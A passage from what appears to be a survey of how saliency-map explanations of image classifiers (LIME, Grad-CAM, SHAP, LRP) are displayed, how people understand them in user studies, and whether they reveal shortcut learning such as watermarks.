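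Heatmap programs commonly divide each map's values by their maximum. Attributions of 0.6 and 0.3 become 1 and 0.5, and so do attributions of 0.02 and 0.01. This preserves the ratio, but the viewer can't tell a map that accounts for most of the score from one that accounts for almost none of it. Stretching the colour scale from the map's minimum to its maximum loses the ratio as well. Patches with attributions of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 become 1, 0.5 and 0, so the last one looks irrelevant although it has half the importance of the first.

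The remedy is to use one colour scale for all the images. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, coloured words by their Shapley values and divided every value by 0.405, the largest in their collection. On that scale, a map with values of 0.02 and 0.01 would correctly appear almost white. However, a single extreme value can make all the other maps pale. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) limits this by setting the ends of the scale at chosen percentiles of the attributions from many images, but values beyond each end then look the same. A common scale also requires attributions with a common unit, which Grad-CAM's rescaled values lack.

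A display can also hide whether a patch raises or lowers the score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which introduced the random-weights test, displays maps in two ways. One takes absolute values, so a patch that raises the score by 0.3 looks the same as one that lowers it by 0.3. The other uses different colours for positive and negative values. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that LIME can similarly highlight the patches with the most negative coefficients in a second colour.

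Two-colour scales have to be centred on zero. If a map runs from −0.1 to 0.5 and the program stretches the colours between those limits, the neutral colour falls at 0.2. A patch with a coefficient of 0.1 then gets the colour for evidence against the class, although it supports the class.

| Display step | Order kept? | Difference kept? | Ratio kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the top five alike | Only between shown and hidden patches | No | No |
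| Divide by the map's own maximum | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stretch from minimum to maximum | Yes | No | No |
| Take absolute values | Only if all signs agree | Only if all signs agree | Only if all signs agree |
| Cap the highest values | Not above the cap | Not above the cap | Not above the cap |
| Use one zero-based scale for all images, with a legend | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these displays shows how well LIME's linear formula fits or how much the coefficients would change if LIME were run again. An explanation with an R² of 0.95 and one with an R² of 0.20 can produce the same picture.

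### Masks, contours and heatmaps

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how the type of display changes people's judgement of the same map. They computed Grad-CAM maps for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs in which the outline of the main object was known. They then drew each map in one of three ways:

- A binary mask showed only the areas above a threshold.
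- Contours marked five levels of importance with coloured lines, like heights on a hiking map.
- A heatmap gave every location its own colour.

Ninety people took part, 49 from an online panel and 41 college students, with 30 assigned to each type of display. Each person completed 60 trials, each showing one photograph with nine versions of its map. The nine versions were of the same type but had different settings, such as the threshold of the mask. Participants selected every version they thought captured the object faithfully, and they could select none. The number selected, from 0 to 9, measured their approval.

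Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose imperfect maps. A third of them covered the object and much else, a third covered only a small part of the object, and a third partly overlapped it. They measured true overlap as the area shared by the map and the object divided by the total area the two cover together, so 1 is a perfect match.

Approval rose with true overlap for all three types of display. Each increase of 0.1 in overlap added about 0.85 approvals for contours, 0.80 for heatmaps and 0.44 for masks (slopes of 8.53, 7.96 and 4.36). The difference between contours and heatmaps was not statistically significant, but participants reported more mental effort with contours (5.6 against 5.0).

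Zhao and colleagues conclude that viewers use the extra detail. In one example, the viewer apparently disregarded dim areas of the heatmap around a polar bear. A mask gives no such cue because everything it shows looks equally important. Some of the gap may also come from the settings. Raising a mask's threshold removes whole areas from view, while contours with a higher starting level still surround the same peak. The nine masks therefore probably differed more from each other than the nine contour drawings did.

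Maps that covered too much got more approvals on average than maps that covered too little (3.59 against 2.41). Among maps that covered too much, the averages were 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks. Maps with scattered values got fewer approvals, especially when they also covered too much. The researchers had expected complicated outlines to produce a difference between the displays, but found none.

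The best threshold also depended on the map. People preferred a high threshold when the map covered too much, because that trimmed the excess, and a low one when the map covered too little. A designer can therefore raise approval by adjusting the threshold without improving the explanation.

The study measured how well participants thought the explanations aligned with an object. Participants were not asked how much more one area mattered than another, so the results do not show that people read magnitudes correctly from contours or heatmaps. Alignment is also not the same as faithfulness. The participants were mostly laypeople, and Grad-CAM's smooth, coarse maps look different from LIME's patches.

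### Reading size from colour and length

More direct evidence on magnitudes comes from text explanations that colour each word by its importance. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 short review sentences with randomly chosen colour intensities. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Since the colours were random, no real model's reasoning could explain the ratings.

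Colour intensity had by far the largest effect, so people did read the scale. But other things also shifted their ratings:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters. A longer word has a larger coloured box.
- The same colour got a lower rating when other words in the sentence were darker.
- Words with a strong emotional charge got higher ratings, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what should matter.
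- Ratings drifted upwards over the 150 sentences.

A replication in German with 25 people confirmed the effects of word length and drift, but not the effect of darker words nearby. In a third experiment, with 60 people and attributions from integrated gradients, the researchers also tried a bar above each word instead of colour. All the bars had the same width, and the effect of word length disappeared, but the effect of a word's rank within its sentence remained.

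Jacovi and colleagues also found that neighbouring words affect how important a word seems. When two words formed a phrase, such as "New York", a dark colour on one could make the other seem more important than its own colour indicated. A dark but unrelated neighbour tended to make a word seem less important. The details differed between random colours and Shapley values.

Superpixels also vary in area and touch their neighbours, often on the same object, so similar distortions are likely in images. Experiments with words cannot establish how large those distortions would be, but they do suggest that a common colour scale will solve only part of the problem. If viewers judge each colour against the others in the same picture, they may still overrate the strongest patch in a pale map.

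Bars are more accurate in principle, but people do not necessarily like them. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), readers of medical documents rated bars less helpful than background colour on systematic reviews (an average of 1.75 against 2.58), and reported more frustration with bars (49 against 30). In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) compared heatmaps and bar charts of the same values in an experiment with 200 people. Heatmaps made the system feel more predictable, but people predicted its answers no better with them. Preference is therefore a poor guide to which display communicates importance correctly.

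They suspect that people underestimate values shown as bars, and recommend filling the empty part of each bar with a second colour so that the maximum is always visible. The second colour is easy to add, but their experiment did not test it.

The choice of colours has had less effect on accuracy. In *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), 455 people judged whether a classifier's answer was correct from heatmaps in three colour scales. Accuracy was 51% overall and did not differ significantly between the scales, while average confidence was 73%. Because accuracy was near chance, the task could hardly have revealed an advantage for any scale. The 78 participants with impaired vision reported lower confidence and more effort, and Cividis, a scale designed for people with colour-vision deficiency, did not eliminate these differences.

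### Adding what the display leaves out

A waterfall plot restores the unit of measurement. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes how the plot starts at the average prediction and adds one bar per feature, each beginning where the previous one ended, until it reaches the prediction for the case being explained. The viewer can see the size of each contribution and that the contributions add up to the difference between the two predictions.

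LIME's coefficients generally do not add up, so a waterfall plot for LIME needs one more bar for the remainder. Suppose the photograph with the six leading patches scores 0.83, its fully masked version scores 0.10, and the other 54 patches have coefficients totalling 0.06. The plot would then contain these steps:

| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fully masked image | | 0.10 |
| Leading patch | +0.400 | 0.500 |
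| Next five patches | +0.189 | 0.689 |
| Other 54 patches | +0.060 | 0.749 |
| Not assigned to any patch | +0.081 | 0.830 |

Numbers on the patches can link the plot to the picture. However, the plot depends on its starting value, called the base value, which means little to most people. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), participants found colour, bars and explicit values useful, but very few found the base value useful. A label such as "score with everything hidden" may work better than "base value". Some participants also thought it odd that red stood for positive contributions.

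Viewers may also need to know which conclusions the numbers do not support. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. Age has a Shapley value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor may infer that the predicted risk would rise if the patient were older. This need not follow, because changing the age can also change the Shapley values of all the other features. In one of their examples, the Shapley value for age rises with age among similar patients, but the patient's predicted risk falls with age.

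Their proposed card states in plain language what the reader can conclude. It also plots the smallest and largest changes in the prediction when the program varies age for 50 similar patients. A wide gap between the two is a warning to the doctor not to read the Shapley values as effects of age.

Günther and colleagues designed the cards for tabular data, but a similar range would be useful for image patches. For the ALL detector, a bar at the frame's LIME coefficient of 1/4 with a range from 0 to 1 would show that the frame's effect depends on the wheels. For the detector that averages its three parts, the range would be a single point at 1/3.

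Displays of uncertainty need careful labels. *VOICE* (2024) draws a second map showing where a gradient explanation is uncertain, and treats a large overlap between this map and the explanation map as a warning. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool for displaying how features interact. When people experienced in machine learning tested it, one mistook the displayed uncertainty for the model's uncertainty about its prediction. A LIME user could likewise confuse the model's uncertainty with sampling error or a poor surrogate fit.

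Showing uncertainty may also make people less confident in their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users reported less confidence when a forecast came with its uncertainty. The study concerned forecasts, not image explanations, and lower confidence is not a disadvantage if the explanation is unreliable.

### A mask or a scale

A simple mask is enough when the viewer only needs to know where to look, as with the snow behind the wolves. It also avoids suggesting more precision than the method has. LIME weighted the parts of the artificial birds poorly, so finely graded colours would have shown mostly error.

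Graded displays can also confuse people. Some of the experts interviewed for *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, found plots of Shapley values hard to understand, and two thought the plots might be misleading. One expert recommended plain text for ordinary consumers. More detail does not always change how people use a map, either. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) cites a study in which performance was the same whether the display used a heatmap or blurred the unimportant areas.

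But a mask does not show the threshold used to make it, so viewers cannot correct for it. It also makes a patch with an attribution of 0.40 look like one with 0.03, a far larger distortion than those caused by word length or neighbouring colours. In both the image and the text experiments, people responded to gradations when they were shown them. Grading is therefore worth the added complexity when the attributions have a stated unit and the surrogate fits well on new masks. When the fit is poor, a mask with a warning is less misleading than a precise-looking scale.

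Even a mask does not need to show exactly five patches. For the six coefficients above, a better display would outline the first patch strongly and the other five faintly, since the data do not separate the fifth from the sixth. The coefficients, the replacement used for hidden patches and the surrogate fit could be printed beside the picture, where they take up little space and a patch's size does not affect how large its coefficient looks.

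## What people understand from explanations

A viewer can read the importance of every patch correctly and still know little about the classifier. Researchers test what people learn from explanations by giving them a task and comparing the answers of groups who saw different explanations or none, and the results depend heavily on the task.

### Five outcomes

Studies often describe their results as "usefulness" or "interpretability", but these words cover at least five outcomes.

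| Outcome | What participants do | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate the explanation as clear or useful | People may like a tidy map that misrepresents the model |
| Trust | Rate how willing they are to rely on the classifier | The classifier may not deserve it |
| Forward simulation | Predict what the classifier will answer | People may just give the right answer, which a good classifier usually gives too |
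| Spotting errors | Judge whether the classifier's answer is right | People may recognise the object without any explanation |
| Joint decisions | Give their own answer with the classifier's help | People may copy a good classifier |

More trust is not always better. In the husky experiment, the explanations worked because they made students trust the classifier less.

Forward simulation, in which people predict a classifier's answers, comes closest to testing understanding, since someone who knows how the classifier decides should be able to predict them. But with photographs, people can also predict many answers without knowing how the classifier decides. If it is right 90% of the time, a person who ignores the explanations and names each object correctly will predict about 90% of its answers. A useful test therefore needs plenty of classifier errors, or images that people can't classify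 by themselves.

A person can also fail the test despite reading the attributions correctly, because classifiers that behave as differently as the ALL and ANY detectors can have the same attributions.

### Early studies with photographs

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested explanations of text classifiers in their 2016 paper on LIME. In one experiment, participants chose which of two classifiers would work better on new data. In another, participants improved a classifier by removing misleading words. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues object that neither experiment had a group without explanations, so participants might have done just as well without LIME.

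Their own study did include such a group. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results, six of which were wrong. Half of the participants also saw layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) heatmaps for these examples. In pilot studies, most participants had preferred LRP to LIME because LRP traces the outlines of objects.

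Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the network's results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer in 14. Both groups averaged less than the 71% they would have scored by always answering "yes", since the network detected the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs.

People mostly failed to predict the network's mistakes. Across both groups, they predicted 79% of its correct detections but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses. They expected the network to be right 67% of the time, but it was right only 43% of the time. People who saw the heatmaps mentioned legs, tails and outlines more often, and the background or colour less often. This shift in attention could be a disadvantage if the network depends on contrast or lighting, which no single region of a heatmap can show.

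Larger studies followed within two years. *HIVE* (2021) tested Grad-CAM and three other visual explanations with nearly 1,000 people. The explanations increased trust even when the classifier was wrong, and they did not help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, 2021) tested decisions made by people and an AI together. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, heatmaps helped people no more than showing them the most similar training pictures. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the AI alone.

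Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used forward simulation with 1,150 people and three different tasks. How much each attribution method helped varied widely from task to task. Grad-CAM, for instance, improved people's predictions for one of the three classifiers but not for the other two, according to a later summary by Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*

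### LIME against two gradient methods

In a single experiment, Kares and colleagues compared LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation on people's opinions, people's performance and mathematical metrics. They recruited graduates in information and communication technology and analysed the answers of 166 of them. About half had never used a heatmap. Each person saw maps from only one method and had to pass a comprehension test before starting.

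The experiment used a ResNet-50 classifier and 12 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, participants saw three photographs with their maps. They then estimated what percentage of photographs in that class the network classifies correctly, and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right. The table gives each group's average. In the last two rows, lower is better.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
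|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in the estimated class accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, but there were small, significant differences in performance. The LIME group's accuracy estimates were off by 3.2 points more than the Grad-CAM group's (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.1), and the guided backpropagation group's were off by 2.2 points more than the Grad-CAM group's. The Grad-CAM group also made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group. LIME and guided backpropagation did not differ significantly on either task.

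All three groups were fairly satisfied with their maps, although their estimates were off by about 20 points. A developer therefore could not have told from satisfaction ratings that one method worked better than the others, or that none worked well.

Every participant saw maps, so the experiment can't show whether any of the maps helped. The error rates of 37% to 40% are also hard to judge. They are slightly better than tossing a coin, as Kares and colleagues note, but a ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the photographs in the test were typical, someone who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time.

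The task was also hard to do with local explanations. Participants had to infer how the network handles a whole class from three maps, each describing its behaviour on a single photograph. A map could be perfectly faithful to that behaviour without supporting the inference.

Grad-CAM's lead may come partly from how its maps were displayed. Following common practice, the researchers laid its colours over a clearly visible photograph. LIME's maps showed the photograph only faintly, and guided backpropagation's maps didn't show it at all. The original appeared directly above each map, but participants in those two groups still had to match the map to the photograph by eye. Kares and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and point out that Grad-CAM also beat LIME in an earlier game-based experiment by Morrison and colleagues. In another comparison, by Khadivpour and colleagues, the two methods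 led to similar accuracy, but only 20 people took part.

### Metrics and performance in the same experiment

Guided backpropagation was not the method that helped people most, although it scored best on four of the seven metrics. Grad-CAM scored best on two and LIME on one.

Such a comparison of only three methods gives little evidence about the metrics in general. Kares and colleagues therefore also checked whether, within each group, people estimated the network's accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. The table lists the statistically significant links.

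| Metric | Best method | Better score, better estimates | Better score, worse estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation, LIME | |
| Insertion | Grad-CAM | | LIME |
| Monotonicity | Guided backpropagation | | Guided backpropagation |
| Share of the map on the object | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation | |
| Entropy | Guided backpropagation | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
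| Sparseness | Grad-CAM | | Guided backpropagation, LIME |
| Average sensitivity | LIME | | Grad-CAM, LIME |

The first three metrics measure faithfulness. Monotonicity is the correlation between the attributions and the score as pixels are added back to the image. Entropy and sparseness measure how concise a map is, and average sensitivity measures how much it changes when the image changes slightly.

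Seven of the 12 significant links ran in the unexpected direction. For example, people who saw LIME's maps made worse estimates for classes with better insertion scores, and people who saw Grad-CAM's or LIME's maps made better estimates when the maps were less stable. Only deletion and the share of the map on the object had no links in the unexpected direction.

Some of these oddities probably arise because Kares and colleagues read the sparseness scale backwards. They treat a low value as the sign of a concise map, but Quantus, the software they used for this metric, computes sparseness as a Gini index, which is high when a few pixels hold most of the importance. Their results are consistent with high sparseness indicating a concise map, since guided backpropagation has both the highest sparseness and the lowest entropy, and low entropy also indicates a concise map. If the scale is reversed,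 both sparseness links run in the expected direction, and guided backpropagation scores best on five metrics instead of four.

The other links are based on only 12 classes. The statistical model accounts for differences in skill between participants but not for differences in difficulty between classes. It therefore treats about 55 people's answers to the same three maps as largely separate evidence, which makes chance patterns look significant. If people judged one class well because its accuracy was close to what they would have guessed anyway, any unusual feature of that class's maps would appear to have helped them. The results are good evidence that no metric was strongly and consistently linked to performance, but weak evidence that better insertion scores or more stable maps harm understanding.

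### Changing only the correctness

When researchers compare existing methods, they cannot tell whether people benefit from a map's faithfulness or its appearance. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by creating their own explanations and varying only how correct they were.

The researchers used time series, curves of values over time, because people recognise objects in photographs too easily. Each curve had 200 points and combined random ups and downs with one meaningful feature 30 points long, either a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The random part contained peaks and valleys of similar size, so the meaningful feature did not stand out. There was no real classifier. The researchers presented the correct classes as an AI's decisions, so they knew exactly which part of each curve determined the answer.

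A heatmap over the curve highlighted a region of constant length. In the fully correct version, this region covered the meaningful feature exactly. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. Even a fully correct heatmap did not reveal the answer, because it showed where the feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley.

Each of the 200 participants worked with one level of correctness. They first predicted the AI's decision for 20 curves and learned after each one whether they were right. They then predicted 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

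| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. At 70%, the highlighted region had moved by only nine points on a curve of 200, but this brought average accuracy close to the level expected from guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

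Accuracy showed no further meaningful drop from 70% to 55%, and Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. But at 70%, accuracy was already down to 54.4%, only 4.4 points above chance. The researchers counted a drop as meaningful if it could be as large as ten points, and accuracy could have fallen that far only if the heatmaps had led people to do worse than chance. The results fit a threshold, but they also fit a steady decline that stops once people are guessing.

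Participants differed widely, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, while many others stayed near 50%. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them.

Participants who predicted well did not always describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 successful participants with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine named a different pattern and two named none. Some may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. Others may have had trouble with the format, since 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured areas, not the shape of the curve beneath them.

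People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With 55% overlap, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when the heatmaps were fully correct. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy in the fully correct group (0.28 to 0.43), but in the other groups there was in most cases almost no correlation. A developer relying on these ratings would learn least from them when the explanations were wrong.

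This is the best evidence so far that correctness itself affects understanding, because the heatmaps looked alike in all four groups. But the percentages don't correspond to any score for a real method. A heatmap with 70% overlap is not comparable to a surrogate with an R² of 0.70, and LIME's errors don't usually shift the right region slightly to one side. Everyone saw a heatmap, so it is also unclear whether the worst ones misled people or just failed to help.

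### Recognising the object

User studies published with new explanation methods often use a much easier task. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) proposes computing Shapley values for shapes in the image instead of superpixels. The method finds connected bright or dark areas, which can be nested, and labels each by size and form, for example as a large elongated shape.

The study involved 43 people and 150 ImageNet photographs. Participants saw a heatmap beside a photograph in which only the most important area was visible, and answered the question "What is this object?" by choosing from four classes or "not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method. They then saw the whole photograph with its correct label and picked the heatmap that explained it best. The table combines these results with the deletion and insertion scores on ImageNet.

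| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Objects recognised | Share of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphoSHAP | 0.126 | 0.876 | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 0.175 | 0.792 | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.253 | 0.685 | 91.7% | 15.2% |

Prabhakaran and colleagues call the first task forward simulation, but participants had to name the object rather than predict the classifier's answer. For the husky classifier, a faithful map of the "wolf" score would leave only snow visible, and hardly anyone could name the animal from that. A map of the wolf's face would be wrong about the classifier but would get nearly full marks. The test therefore rewards maps that show the object, whether or not the classifier uses it.

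Even on this test, the metrics did not predict how well people performed. Grad-CAM had by far the worst deletion and insertion scores of the three methods, but people recognised slightly more objects with it than with MorphoSHAP. The gap was two percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 244 trials per method. People clearly preferred MorphoSHAP's maps, but this does not show that they learned more from them. The difference in decision times was small and not statistically significant.

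Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, had also treated recognition as a measure of understanding. Their participants watched an almost black picture fill in, starting with the most important pixels, and typed the name of the object as soon as they recognised it. Three explanation methods led to similar results, so the researchers concluded that all three give people a nearly equal depth of understanding. They compared the methods with maps of the areas that other people had found useful for recognising the object. Those maps contain no information about how the classifier makes its decisions, so a test that uses them as the standard cannot measure knowledge of that classifier.

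*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) studies models that link images with text, such as CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Heatmaps for these models often highlight the wrong object. Given a picture of a dog and the word "cat", the heatmap may highlight the dog, because the model represents the two words in similar ways. The paper's remedy, orthogonal semantic projection, removes what the representation of "cat" shares with related words, then computes the heatmap from the remainder.

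The researchers showed 200 people heatmaps for photographs with at least two kinds of object and asked which class the model was focusing on. The options were two of the objects in the picture and "none of them". People identified the intended class significantly more often, and were more confident in their answers, when the researchers had applied the projection. Participants could not pass this test just by recognising the objects, because they also had to tell from the heatmap which one it singled out.

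But the correct answer was the word the researchers had entered, not a decision made by the model, so a hand-drawn outline of the right object would have received a perfect score. The projection also means that the new heatmap explains the score for an altered version of "cat", while the model continues to use the original. If the model does respond to the dog when given the word "cat", a map that highlights the dog may be accurate.

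Bilgiç and colleagues checked for this by running deletion and insertion tests with the original words. The difference between the two scores, where higher is better, rose from 3.96 to 5.08 for Grad-CAM and barely changed for another method, LeGrad (6.60 and 6.59). So the clearer maps were no less faithful by this measure, although the gain was small. The study's "trust" score is closer to a measure of satisfaction than of trust, because it records how well people thought the heatmap fitted the correct answer after they had seen that answer.

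### Do faithfulness scores predict human benefit?

For explanation methods compared on photographs, faithfulness scores have poorly predicted how much people benefit. Nguyen found that automatic scores correlated poorly with the performance of people working with an AI. Baer and colleagues report that Colin and colleagues also found no clear link between faithfulness scores and forward simulation, and that on some datasets people made worse predictions with the more faithful maps. The mixed results from Kares and colleagues fit this pattern.

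These comparisons could easily miss a benefit, though. The maps differed in colour, detail and complexity as well as in faithfulness, and a faithful map full of scattered dots may help less than a rougher one that people can understand at a glance. The differences in faithfulness were also often small. In Nguyen's study, people often gave the right answer even when the heatmap highlighted the wrong place, probably because they recognised the object themselves. The quality of a map has little effect on people's results when they can do the task without it.

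Faithfulness metrics also disagree with one another, so a weak link between faithfulness and human performance may partly reflect poor measurement of faithfulness. Most of these metrics measure how the classifier responds to altered versions of one image, while participants have to predict its answers to new, unaltered photographs.

Baer and colleagues' experiment had none of these problems, and it showed that correctness clearly mattered. Correctness was not enough by itself, since more than half of the people with fully correct heatmaps still predicted fewer than 80% of the decisions. It is reasonable to conclude that a seriously wrong explanation will usually prevent people from understanding the model. But a small lead on a faithfulness metric is no reason to expect people to understand the model better, so a developer's claim that an explanation helps people requires a test with people.

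Such a test should include a group without explanations. Kares and colleagues had no such group, so their results show that LIME helped less than Grad-CAM, but not whether it helped more than no explanation. Baer and colleagues suggest that future experiments should also vary the model's accuracy separately from the explanation's correctness, because the two coincided in theirs. The husky classifier would suit a test of what people understand. One group could see maps that correctly highlight the snow, a second maps in the same style that highlight the animal, and a third no maps. All three would then predict the classifier's answer for new photographs of huskies in snow. People who relied on their own eyes would say "husky", so an answer of "wolf" would indicate that they had understood the classifier.

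## What a shortfall costs: missed shortcuts, wrong inferences and misplaced reliance

A poor explanation does harm when someone acts on it. A developer may release a classifier that relies on a shortcut, or a clinician may abandon a correct diagnosis. Experiments have demonstrated some of these harms, mostly where the attributions were unfaithful or the display did not help people. The harm from an incomplete sum of attributions is easy to calculate, but it is still only inferred because experiments have not isolated it.

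### Highlighting whatever stands out

Developers search heatmaps for shortcuts because a classifier that relies on one can still score well on test images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that these images often contain the same misleading cues as the training images. In the best-known case, from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. An LRP heatmap had highlighted the tag.

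Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether such highlighting really reveals a shortcut. A watermark stands out from the photograph beneath it, so a method might highlight it whatever the network has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 9,600 photographs, in three versions:

- **Confounded:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped to predict the class.
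- **Balanced:** half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class.
- **No watermark:** the training images were left as they were.

The table shows how well each kind of network separated cats from dogs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
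|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row did much worse when the watermark stopped predicting the class, so they had clearly learned a shortcut. The networks in the second row had not learned one.

Clark and colleagues then explained every test image with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. For each map, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, for all three kinds of network. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training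 images were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. A developer who saw the watermark highlighted could therefore hardly tell whether the network was using it as a shortcut.

Some of that highlighting may still have been faithful to the networks. The networks trained without watermarks gave the highest ratios, and their performance fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced test images, so the unfamiliar watermark did affect their scores. A network trained on balanced images may use the watermark's pixels to work out what lies underneath, which Clark and colleagues call suppression. In both cases, a faithful attribution can lead a developer looking for shortcuts to conclude wrongly that the network has learned one. If the developer then tries to correct the network, its accuracy may fall with no benefit.

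The results of a second experiment are harder to reconcile with the maps being faithful. The researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones, and trained new networks that performed just as well. With Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, adding the watermark lowered the importance assigned to its area. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of network. A likely reason is that integrated gradients gives little importance to pixels with values close to the reference value, which is commonly zero. A bright watermark has values far from zero in the usual encoding but close to zero in the reversed one.

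LIME may be less likely to highlight a patch just because it is bright, since its coefficients depend on how the score changes when the patch is removed. This experiment cannot confirm that because LIME was not among the five methods tested.

Maps can also miss a shortcut when the cue is absent. The confounded networks used the lack of a watermark as evidence for a cat, yet the maps gave the area where it would have been no more importance than the rest of the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch. It classified a sheep without the patch as a cow, and Grad-CAM could not show why because the patch was not in the picture. The researchers found the patch by tracing the prediction back to the most influential training images.

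Adebayo and colleagues, who introduced the random-weights test, warned in 2022 that post-hoc explanations may fail to reveal shortcuts the user does not already suspect. The watermark results add a practical reason for that warning, because a developer who does not suspect a particular shortcut has to sort the real ones from everything else that stands out.

### Shortcuts that maps did find

Explanations have also done well in tests with planted shortcuts. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that had learned to associate a white square in the corner with cars. It classified 98% of the marked test images correctly but only 63% of the clean ones. On marked images, plain gradient maps peaked in the corner in 96% of cases and Grad-CAM maps in 100%.

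On clean images, without the square, the figures were 56% and 92%. Grad-CAM therefore pointed to an absent cue here, which it had failed to do for the sheep. But someone who didn't know about the white square would learn little from a peak over an empty corner.

Patterns are easier to notice when many saliency maps are examined together. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful regions, such as "sky" or "road", and tabulates how much importance each region receives across all the images. The tables revealed shortcuts even when they appeared in only a small fraction of the images.

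A similar approach worked for sound. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading cues in the training data, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. Pooled explanations identified three precisely but identified the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. They did not indicate shortcuts in classifiers that had none. However, pooling cannot correct a method that highlights watermarks in every network, because the same error would appear in every map.

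### Conclusions about how people judge images

Scientists sometimes explain a network to learn about people. If a network predicts human judgements well, its heatmaps might show which cues people use. Re Depaolini and Hasson tested this idea with ratings of how authentic AI-generated pictures look.

They used 1,367 pictures that 25 people had rated for authenticity. They froze the image-processing layers of six pretrained networks and trained a small network on top of each to predict the average rating. Predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.50 to 0.63. Because people disagree about authenticity, even a perfect predictor could not have exceeded about 0.82.

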